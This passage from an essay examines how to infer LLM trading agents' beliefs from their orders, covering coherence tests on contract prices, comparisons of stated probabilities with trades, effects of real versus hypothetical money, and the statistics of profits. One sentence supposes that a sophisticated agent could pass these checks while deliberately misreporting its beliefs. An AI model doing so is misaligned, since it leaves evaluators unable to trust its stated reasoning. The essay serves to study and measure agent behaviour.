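All of these results concern stated probabilities. Nobody could trade against the models, so the profits are hypothetical and serve as a measure of incoherence. It is also hard to predict from these results how coherent a trading agent would be. Prediction Arena's agents saw all their Kalshi contracts in one prompt, which should help them stay coherent. But the prompt also listed their recent losses, which could distort their answers as the notes about coffee and phone batteries did.

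### From single probabilities to ranges

A trade gives only a range for the agent's credence, so an analyst testing several trades checks whether one probability distribution fits all the ranges. Dragonevskiy restates Walley's 1991 result that a set of ranges avoids a guaranteed loss if and only if such a distribution exists.

Let l_i and u_i be the lower and upper limits for event i, with 0 or 1 where the trades give no limit. The analyst looks for outcome probabilities π_j that are at least zero, add up to 1, and make t as small as possible, with t ≥ 0 and

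l_i − t ≤ Σ_j M_ij π_j ≤ u_i + t for every event i.

If t is zero, the trades fit a single probability distribution. Otherwise, t is the smallest amount by which the analyst would have to loosen the limits to make them fit.

Suppose an agent buys YES on a high temperature of "80°F or more" at 47 cents and NO on "75°F or more" at 58 cents, with fees included. The first purchase implies a credence of at least 0.47 in 80°F or more. The second implies a credence of at most 0.42 in 75°F or more. But any day that reaches 80°F has also reached 75°F, so the second event can't be less likely than the first. The agent has paid $1.05 for two contracts that together pay at most $1:

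| High temperature | "80°F or more" YES pays | "75°F or more" NO pays | Agent's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75°F | $0 | $1 | −$0.05 |
| 75–79°F | $0 | $0 | −$1.05 |
| 80°F or more | $1 | $0 | −$0.05 |

Here t is 0.025, because lowering the first limit and raising the second by that much makes them both 0.445.

An agent that instead bought YES on "75°F or more" at 58 cents and NO on "80°F or more" at 47 cents would also pay $1.05. It would get $2 if the temperature landed between 75°F and 79°F and $1 otherwise, which is a good bet for anyone who thinks that range is more than 5% likely. The analyst therefore has to check what the contracts pay out in each outcome, as well as what they cost.

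Passing the test is weak evidence of coherence, because purchases at market prices set only loose limits on an agent's credences. An agent might incoherently have a credence of 0.60 in a temperature of 80°F or more but only 0.50 in 75°F or more. If YES on the first costs 40 cents and NO on the second costs 45, the agent buys both. The trades show only that its credence is at least 0.40 in the first and at most 0.55 in the second, which is compatible with coherence.

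Sensible market prices also make guaranteed losses rare. In the example, the two contracts together pay $1 unless the temperature lands between 75 and 79. If market prices imply a 15% chance of that range, the pair is worth 85 cents, and spreads and fees would have to add 20 cents to bring the cost to $1.05. An agent with contradictory credences may trade for weeks without buying such a pair at the same time.

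Rerunning the model at different prices makes the test much stronger. If the agent above keeps buying YES on "80°F or more" up to 60 cents and NO on "75°F or more" up to 50 cents, it contradicts itself, because it would pay $1.10 for a pair of contracts that can return at most $1.

The analyst can also check coherence on a single event. An agent that will pay up to 55 cents for YES and, in a fresh session, up to 52 cents for NO would pay as much as $1.07 for a guaranteed dollar. Limits of 42 cents for each would not be contradictory. The agent would decline to bet when YES was priced between 42 and 58 cents, as de Finetti's successors allow.

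A thorough check can be impractical when there are many possible outcomes. Contracts on six temperature thresholds for one city and day divide the outcomes into only seven groups, but twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations. Dragonevskiy notes that checking complete coherence is computationally hard in general. For most trading records, an analyst would do better to test small groups of closely related contracts.

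### Contradictory trades from coherent beliefs

New information is the most common reason a coherent agent ends up with a guaranteed loss. An agent might buy YES on "80°F or more" at 47 cents in the morning, read at noon that a cold front will arrive early, and then buy NO on "75°F or more" at 58 cents. Each purchase may have matched its credences at the time. The test should therefore use trades that the agent made with the same information, preferably in the same cycle. Prediction Arena's agents could search the web between orders, so the analyst also has to check whether they learned anything between the trades being compared.

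A model may reach different opinions on different occasions, even without new information. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for probabilities that continued from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had followed. A model that places contradictory orders in separate cycles may therefore have an unstable opinion but reason coherently within each cycle.

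Some purchases are insurance against losses on other bets. Suppose an agent has bet most of its account on hot weather in nearby cities. It gives "75°F or more" a probability of 0.50, but buys NO at 58 cents because that contract pays on cool days, when its other bets lose. If the analyst treats the price as a measure of belief, the agent appears to give "75°F or more" a probability of 0.42 or less. That figure may conflict with one inferred from another trade, even though the agent's actual credences are coherent. The analyst should exclude such hedges, or at least report the result with and without them.

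Closing orders look even more like Dutch books. An agent that buys YES on "80°F or more" at 47 cents and later closes the position by buying NO at 58 cents loses 5 cents whatever the temperature, but it may only have sold after the price fell. The test should exclude orders that close a position and purchases made for resale, as when reading a single trade.

The contracts must also be related in the way the analyst assumes. Two contracts on a city's high temperature don't contradict each other if one settles on a thermometer at the airport and the other on a thermometer downtown. If both use the same thermometer but the agent thought they used different ones, it misread the rules, but its beliefs about the weather may still be coherent.

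Prediction Arena would be a good place to run this test on real trades. Its Kalshi list included temperature series for New York, Miami and Denver, and weather made up most of the settled positions. Zhang and colleagues don't report running the test, so it is unknown how often the agents bought combinations that were certain to lose.

### Comparing stated probabilities with orders

An agent's orders can be coherent with one another and still conflict with the probabilities it states. To check this, the developer has the agent state a probability before each order and logs it with the order's price, fee and size. The stated probability should fall within the range of credences implied by the order.

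In the earlier rate-cut example, YES cost 54 cents and NO cost 53, fees included. An agent that states a probability of 0.60 should buy YES if it buys anything. If it buys NO, its order contradicts its stated probability. If it states 0.53 and buys YES, it pays only one cent more than its stated probability justifies, and forgetting the fee would explain the difference.

Order size gives another check. At a price of 40 cents, a full-Kelly bettor stakes about 8% of its bankroll when it states a probability of 0.45 and 25% when it states 0.55. A more cautious agent stakes less in both cases but should still stake more at 0.55. The analyst can therefore check whether stakes rise with the gap between stated probability and price, without knowing how risk-averse the agent is. The comparison should use trades at similar prices, with the same bankroll and limits.

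The agent also has to specify the exact event its probability refers to. In Nof1's early tests, GPT-5 used the phrase "EMA20 reclaim" in its trading plan and was later unsure how to apply it. A probability attached to such a vague plan can't be compared with a price.

If a model states its probability in the same session as its order, it may choose the order to match the "60%" it has just written, which would make the two agree more than they otherwise would. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid this by asking for probabilities and decisions in separate sessions. But a model may then reason differently in each session and reach different opinions.

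A compromise is to let the model research and reason about the event once, without stating a probability, then copy the session and have the model give its probability in one copy and place its order in the other. Smolin and Wilder used this design in one of their experiments and found that answers based on the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that weren't, sometimes by a wide margin.

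### Experiments on words and actions

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on three kinds of problem: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment will go. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked 16 questions, in different forms, about each case. Three questions asked how likely the event was. The other 13 asked for a decision, and four of those 13 offered a bet.

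A bet gained r points if the event happened and lost 1 point if it didn't, so a model that maximised its expected points would accept if its credence was above 1/(r + 1). When r is 2, this threshold is the same as for buying YES at about 33 cents. Other questions gave the model a probability threshold, or penalties for false alarms and missed cases, that implied the same decision.

They then looked for a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, that could predict all 16 answers. In their statistical model, the chance that the language model acts depends on that number z through

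logit(chance of acting) = α + β × logit(z).

The values of α and β differ from question to question. The language model is equally likely to act or not when logit(z) is −α/β. This gives the threshold the model uses, which the researchers can compare with the threshold the question called for.

For the most capable models, decisions and the beliefs inferred from probability questions predicted each other well. These predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A single stated probability had more than 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. This is the best evidence so far that asking a strong model for a probability reveals something that also governs its bets.

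Weaker models often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this. Risk aversion would make refusals harder to interpret than acceptances. If a model accepts a bet at 33 cents only when its credence is above 0.45, an acceptance still shows a credence above 0.33, but a refusal doesn't show a credence below 0.33.

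The winnings in these bets were hypothetical points, and the equivalent prices were all 33 cents or less. The results may not hold for a contract priced at 80 cents, or for a market where the price itself is evidence.

Yamin and colleagues asked whether a model's decisions reveal information that its stated probabilities leave out. They gave 200 cases from each of four medical tasks to Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 at two settings. If a stated probability reflects all the information the model has about a patient, then among patients with the same stated probability, those the model diagnoses as ill should be ill no more often than the rest.

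In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained some information that the stated probability did not. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. For DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the uncertainty range for that average includes zero. The strongest models' stated probabilities therefore reflected nearly all of what guided their decisions.

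When applied to trading, this test should compare only contracts with the same stated probability and the same price. Suppose an agent states 60% for many contracts, buys YES on those priced at 40 cents, and passes over those priced at 60. If prices reflect information the agent lacks, the contracts it passed over will pay more often, even though the agent left nothing out of its stated probability. If contracts with larger stakes still pay more often after this matching, the agent's stakes reflect something that its stated probabilities don't.

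Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities agreed with one another. For example, the probability that a patient has a disease should equal the average of the probabilities with and without a particular symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is to be present or absent. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do well on this check, so both checks are worth running on a trading agent. A sophisticated agent could still pass both while deliberately misreporting its beliefs, by choosing statements and actions that fit together.

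### Stated probabilities in betting and trading records

In their World Cup experiment, Ding and colleagues recorded each model's probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss as well as its bet of virtual money, so the two can be compared. Before Brazil played Norway, for example, one model gave Brazil a 55% chance of winning and bet $40 on that result.

Claude's bets show why the analyst has to take the price into account. Claude bet against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets. The four models named the same most likely outcome in 92% of matches and gave probabilities close to the market's, so Claude must often have bet on an outcome that it considered less likely than another. This can be coherent, because buying an outcome at 25 cents makes sense at a credence of 0.30, even if the favourite has a credence of 0.45. Smolin and Wilder cite earlier work by Pal and colleagues as evidence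 that models' stated beliefs and actions disagree, and Yamin and colleagues describe that work as testing whether bets go in the same direction as beliefs. In a market, such a test would have to compare the belief with the price.

Grok's record is more suspicious. Grok bet on all 104 matches, while Gemini bet on 103, Claude on 73 and ChatGPT on 55. The bookmaker's three prices for a match added up to about $1.05 on average, but a model's three probabilities add up to 1. If a model's probabilities agree with the bookmaker's, every outcome is therefore slightly overpriced by those probabilities. Grok's probabilities followed the market's closely, so it probably placed many bets that they didn't justify. This is only a suspicion, because the odds Grok found online may have been better than the archived ones. Ding and colleagues have published the data, so anyone can check this match by match.

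Alpha Arena used real money but recorded only a confidence score that wasn't tied to a defined event. Across Nof1's runs, the models' scores differed consistently, with no apparent link to performance. However, some models may use higher numbers than others for the same level of confidence. A comparison across models can't show whether each model's high-scoring trades did better than its low-scoring ones. Testing that would require the score and result of each trade. Because the prompt tied position size to confidence, the analyst should compare percentage returns instead of dollar profits.

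Prediction Arena is the most promising real-money record because its agents' reasoning should contain probabilities. Zhang and colleagues leave for later a calibration study that would compare those probabilities with market prices. This would measure agreement with the market, so an agent that copied every price would score perfectly. Calibration usually means comparing probabilities with how often the events happen.

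Probabilities taken from the agents' reasoning also need checking, since a model may choose a trade first and then write a number that justifies it. The analyst can rerun the saved prompts in new sessions that ask for a probability but don't mention trading. Suppose an agent wrote 0.55 before buying YES at 50 cents, and the reruns show the model the same price. If it answers around 0.55, the original number probably reflects its opinion. If it answers around 0.45, the agent may have produced the higher number to support its purchase.

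## What real money and realised profit add

Many experiments comparing models' bets with their probabilities used points or virtual money. In Alpha Arena and Prediction Arena, models traded with real money. This makes them stricter tests of belief in some ways, but most of what real money adds concerns the market rather than the model.

### What only a real order can test

Like real-money trading, paper trading at live prices involves events that haven't happened yet, and a simulator can charge the exchange's fees. *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) also simulated the purchases, using order books (the lists of waiting offers) saved from thousands of Polymarket contracts in February 2026. Each simulated order took the cheapest offers first. The two models that made a profit at stakes of up to $10 earned less as the maximum stake rose towards $1,000, because large orders used up the cheap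 offers.

A saved order book can't show how other traders would have reacted, or who would have reached an offer first. Suppose an agent tries to buy YES at 52 cents. Half the time, good news has just come out, the true probability is 58%, and other traders have already taken the 52-cent offers. The other half of the time, the true probability is 50% and the offers are still there. A simulator that fills every order shows an average profit of 2 cents a contract. On a real exchange, the agent's orders fill only when the true probability is 50%, so it loses an average of 2 cents a contract.

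Real fills are therefore useful for judging whether an agent can make money, but much less so for inferring its credence, because the agent tried to buy at 52 cents in both cases.

### A loss that falls on someone else

Nof1 supplied the money in Alpha Arena, and individual owners supplied it in DX Terminal Pro. When a trade failed, these funders lost money, and the model received a prompt showing a smaller balance.

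An instruction to maximise profit may be enough to make an agent's bets evidence of its credences. To infer a credence from a bet, we need the bettor to want the payoff, but the bettor doesn't have to suffer from a loss. A fund manager's trades can show what she thinks of a company even though the money belongs to her clients. Zhang and colleagues told Prediction Arena's agents to maximise profit. An agent that pursues this goal has reason to buy at 40 cents only if its credence is above 0.40, just as a person betting her savings does. But this argument works equally well for a simulated balance, so if the instruction supplies the motive, real dollars add nothing to it.

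However, a model may follow the instruction to make a profit only loosely. A careless fund manager can lose her job, but a model faces no such consequence if it writes a betting formula and forgets to use it. The profit goal also competes with the rest of the prompt. Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* ran a simulated stock market in which prompts gave agents their strategies, and concluded that language models "do not care about money, unless instructed to do so" and that they follow their instructions even at a loss. The first finding supports using an instruction as the motive, but the second means that a losing order may show obedience instead of a mistaken belief. Prediction Arena's prompt listed winning patterns for the agents to repeat, so an agent might have bought a contract because it resembled an earlier success.

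An instructed goal seems good enough for inferring an agent's credence from the side of a trade it takes, provided that the agent demonstrably acts on that goal. A researcher can test this without real money by checking whether the agent stops buying when the price rises.

### What models do when told about the stakes

A description of the stakes can change a model's choices even when nothing is at stake. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. They estimated the sure amount at which each model switched. A model that prefers the gamble to 9 sure tokens but prefers 10 sure tokens to the gamble scores 9.5, the closest score to risk-neutral that the method can give.

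Gemini 3.8 Flash switched at 9.5 tokens when choosing for itself, at 9.1 when choosing for a person, and at about 8.4 when each of the person's tokens was worth $10. Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 for itself and 8.0 for a person, and adding money made no detectable difference. GPT-5.6 stayed at 9.5 throughout. Other consequences tested included extra computing power for the model. Eight of the nine models responded to at least one consequence, and 18 of the 20 statistically reliable shifts were towards caution.

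Nobody paid out anything, so the wording alone caused these shifts. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open whether the models took the stakes to be real.

More caution should mainly affect the size of an agent's trades, not the price at which it stops buying. But a researcher who measures risk aversion with play tokens may underestimate the caution of an agent that trades a customer's savings. The probabilities inferred from the size of its trades would then be too close to the market price.

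In another test with hypothetical dollars, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid risk when the gamble was worth $10, and about 15% when it was worth $10 million. By contrast, according to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), people in an experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury were about equally cautious with small and large hypothetical sums, and were more cautious with large sums only when the payoffs were real. The models thus responded to large hypothetical sums somewhat as people respond to large real ones. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from human behaviour in their training data, or that safety training made them more careful when a decision has larger consequences.

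Real payment changes what people do in some experiments but not in others. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) includes an experiment in which people took fewer risks when the payoffs were real. But *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) found no difference between real and hypothetical payoffs when people chose between earlier and later payments. The hypothetical choices were also no noisier than the paid ones, which is evidence against the common worry that people answer carelessly when nothing is at stake.

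### Varying the description and the money separately

Prediction Arena had both real and simulated accounts, but comparing them can't show how real money affects a model, because the paper-trading group used different models, ran for three days, and had every order filled. The paper-trading group's best result on Kalshi, a 1.22% gain by GPT-5.4, came from five trades. Zhang and colleagues warn that market movements alone could produce a difference of 5% over so short a period.

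The second fleet that Barton and colleagues studied also had both kinds of account. Comparing the two kinds within that fleet could also mislead, because people who risk their own money may choose different settings and write more careful instructions.

A cleaner experiment would use the same model and the same saved situations, and vary two things independently:

| | Orders go to the exchange | Orders go to a simulator |
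|---|---|---|
| Prompt describes the money as real | Ordinary live trading | The model is told of a risk that doesn't exist |
| Prompt describes the money as simulated | The model is told it is practising, but the money is real | Ordinary paper trading |

A model writes its first order before anyone sends it, so the order's destination can't affect it. Any difference in first orders between the two rows must come from the description or from chance. Researchers can test the description's effect by replaying saved prompts, without staking any money. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the purchase rate from 50% to 60%, they would need about 390 runs with each description.

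The columns can differ only after the first order, as agents learn of rejected orders, partial fills and changed balances. If the simulator also rejects orders when too few contracts are on offer, most of the remaining difference comes from how other traders react. This part of the experiment needs real money and several weeks of trading. The account's owner would have to agree to let a model trade real money that the model believes is simulated.

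The researchers should record the price at which the model stops buying, how much it stakes, how much research it does, and how often it misreads a contract. If describing the money as real changes only the stake, it has probably changed how cautious the model is. If the stopping price becomes more consistent from run to run, the model may be working more carefully when it thinks the money is real.

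The model might not believe the description. Researchers can check by copying each session after the order and asking in the copy how likely it is that the money is real. If the answers are the same under both descriptions, the experiment hasn't tested the effect of believing that the money is real.

### How many bets it takes

Profit seems to be a simple test of an agent's beliefs, but it takes many bets to distinguish skill from luck. Suppose an agent buys contracts at 50 cents on independent events that each have a true probability of 55%. Its average profit is 5 cents a contract, but each contract gains or loses 50 cents. If r is the true probability and e is the edge over the price, the number of bets needed for the expected average profit to be two standard errors above zero is

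n = 4r(1 − r) / e².

With r at 0.55 and e at 0.05, n is 396.

| True probability at a price of 50 cents | Bets needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 2,500 |
| 55% | about 400 |
| 60% | about 100 |

After 400 bets, an agent with a true 55% chance of winning each bet has only an even chance of a profit more than two standard errors above zero. It needs about 800 bets for an 80% chance. A fee of 1.75 cents reduces its edge from 5 cents to 3.25 cents, and it then needs about 940 bets, rather than 400, for an even chance.

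Prediction Arena's six models had 700 settled positions on Kalshi, or about 117 each. If those had been independent bets at 50 cents, a model would have needed a true edge of about 9 percentage points for that edge to equal two standard errors. Most were weather contracts, and some won or lost together. If the positions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group and none between groups, 117 positions would be equivalent to 39 independent ones, and the required edge would rise to about 15 points. Pooling all 700 positions would give a more precise estimate of the models' average performance, but not of any single model's performance.

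The losses are also weak evidence about the models' beliefs. Zhang and colleagues put the typical spread at 2 to 5 cents. At a price of 50 cents, buying and reselling a contract costs that spread plus two fees of 1.75 cents, or 11% to 17% of the stake. An agent with no edge that bought and resold contracts with its whole account one to three times would lose roughly the 16% to 31% that these models lost.

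The same model can earn quite different returns from one run to the next. In the stock-trading backtests in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026), two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. That is more than the 4 points between the top two models in Prediction Arena. Wang's agents bought the stocks with the most positive news but earned just as much without the headlines, so even a reliable profit would not have shown that they read the news correctly.

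Sometimes the profit comes from a part of the system other than the language model. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper-trading account that gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund that tracks the US stock market gained 14.4%. The system was designed to use language models as analysts, but this account ran on fixed fallback rules. An observer who knew only the design might have credited the models with the gain.

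An exchange's rules can create profits too. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) cites Crane and Vinson's finding that a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of the 2020 US election on the exchange PredictIt would have profited only on near-certain contracts. Fees and position limits kept the prices of those contracts below $1, so the profit would not have been evidence of better forecasting.

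Yupeng Zhang and colleagues (2026) test trading decisions more directly. They compare a stock's returns while the agent held it with its returns during the rest of the same day, and adjust for how often the agent chose to hold. The agents' timing was consistently bad. Much of the effect disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the agents' decisions, so the timing was mostly responsible. For event contracts, an analyst could randomly switch the agent's purchases between YES and NO, at the prices available when it bought, and see how often the random choices earn as much as the agent did. The analyst should switch related contracts together.

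### When better forecasts don't make money

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) explains why more accurate forecasts do not always earn more profit. For one betting strategy, it divides expected profit into the forecaster's accuracy advantage over the market, a term for the distance between the forecast and the price, and a loss from the market's limited liquidity.

The first two parts are easy to derive if squared error is the measure of accuracy. Let p be the agent's forecast, q the price and r the true probability, and let the agent buy p − q contracts, or sell if that number is negative. Before costs, its expected profit is

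(p − q)(r − q) = ½[(q − r)² − (p − r)² + (p − q)²].

The first square is the market's error, the second is the agent's, and the third measures their disagreement. In the earlier example, an overconfident agent gave contracts priced at 30 cents an 80% chance of paying, but only 40% of them paid. Under this strategy, it buys half a contract and makes an average of 5 cents. The three squares are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.25, so the disagreement more than offsets the agent's larger error.

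Under this strategy, a forecaster that is more accurate than the market makes a profit on average, before costs. Under other strategies, it may not. In their Prophet Arena benchmark, Yang and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned by staking $1 on every contract, on the side its forecast favoured. GPT-5's Brier score was slightly better than the market's (0.184 against 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error), but it would have got back only 94.3 cents for each dollar staked.

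This result is weak evidence that GPT-5's forecasts were bad. A program that repeated the market's probabilities would have got back 89.9 cents under the same rule, so the rule lost money even for a forecaster that agreed with the market. The rule required a bet on every contract, including those where neither side looked profitable. Equal stakes also make small errors on unlikely events expensive. Suppose a model gives 3% to an event with a true probability of 1%, and YES costs 2 cents. A dollar buys 50 contracts, which return 50 cents on average. The same error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score.

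PolyBench measured accuracy as the share of trades that picked the winning side. Each model staked $10 multiplied by its confidence score, and software discarded trades with a score below 0.6.

| Model | Correct side | Average confidence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 0.855 | +6.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 0.859 | +17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 0.862 | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 0.836 | −17.8% |
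| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5% | 0.838 | −11.4% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 0.871 | −9.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.6% | 0.808 | −25.2% |

Gemini was right more often than MiMo but earned less. Trinity was wrong more often than right, yet lost less than Grok. Like Prediction Arena's win rates, the share of correct picks does not account for what the models paid.

MiMo's profit is also hard to distinguish from luck. Its average return per trade was only 0.02 standard deviations. Even if all of its roughly 5,200 predictions had become independent trades, that average would be only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. Some of the largest gains in the benchmark came from single trades that returned more than 1,000%. Grok's loss is much harder to attribute to luck, because its average return was −0.17 standard deviations over a similar number of predictions.

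All seven models did better when they staked more on trades with higher confidence scores than when they staked the same on each. Cheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have some sense of when they are right. However, a model that simply gave higher scores to favourites could show a similar improvement, because contracts on favourites are more expensive and trading costs take a smaller share of the stake. A one-cent cost is 10% of the price of a 10-cent contract and about 1% of the price of a 90-cent one.

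Training a model to predict better can reduce its profits. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small Qwen model to predict whether bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. The trained model predicted more accurately than the untrained one but earned less in simulated trading. According to Wang and colleagues, the most accurate version lost 14.8%. The training rewarded each correct prediction equally, however far the price moved. A trader that gains 0.5% on each of nine days and loses 8% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses money overall.

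### Why trades contain too many of a model's mistakes

An agent that buys only when its estimate differs from the market price doesn't trade a random sample of contracts. A large difference may come from information that the price doesn't reflect, or from an error in the agent's estimate. The larger the agent's usual errors are compared with the market's, the more likely it is that the agent's estimate is wrong.

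Suppose the model's probabilities have a typical error of 10 percentage points and the market's have a typical error of 5. Assume that the errors are independent, follow bell curves, and are equally likely to be too high or too low. On average, the share of any disagreement that comes from the model's error is

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8.

If the model gives an event a 65% probability and YES costs 50 cents, its estimate is expected to be 12 points too high, so the true probability is about 53% on average. The estimate implies an edge of 15 cents, but the real edge is about 3 cents on average, which a fee of 1.75 cents and a modest spread could use up.

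An analyst who looked only at such trades would find that events the model rated at 65% happened 53% of the time, and might call the model badly overconfident, even though its errors would average out to zero across all contracts. PolyBench's figures may have this problem, because Cheng and colleagues left out every contract that a model skipped. Each model also chose which contracts to skip, so Gemini's 75% and MiniMax's 42.6% are scores on different sets of questions.

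An agent that bets more when it disagrees more with the market price puts the most money on the contracts where its errors are likely to be largest. This probably helps explain why Raven-Agent's replay lost 55.5% when stakes rose with the claimed edge, compared with 10.7% when all stakes were equal.

A credence inferred from an order is still valid despite this selection. If the model believes an event is 65% likely and buys at 50 cents, the purchase correctly shows a credence above 0.50, even if the belief is mistaken. The selection becomes a problem when an analyst uses the profits to judge how accurate the model's beliefs are in general. To avoid this problem, the developer can have the agent record a probability for every contract it considers, including those it doesn't trade. The analyst can then score all the forecasts against the outcomes and report the traded contracts separately.
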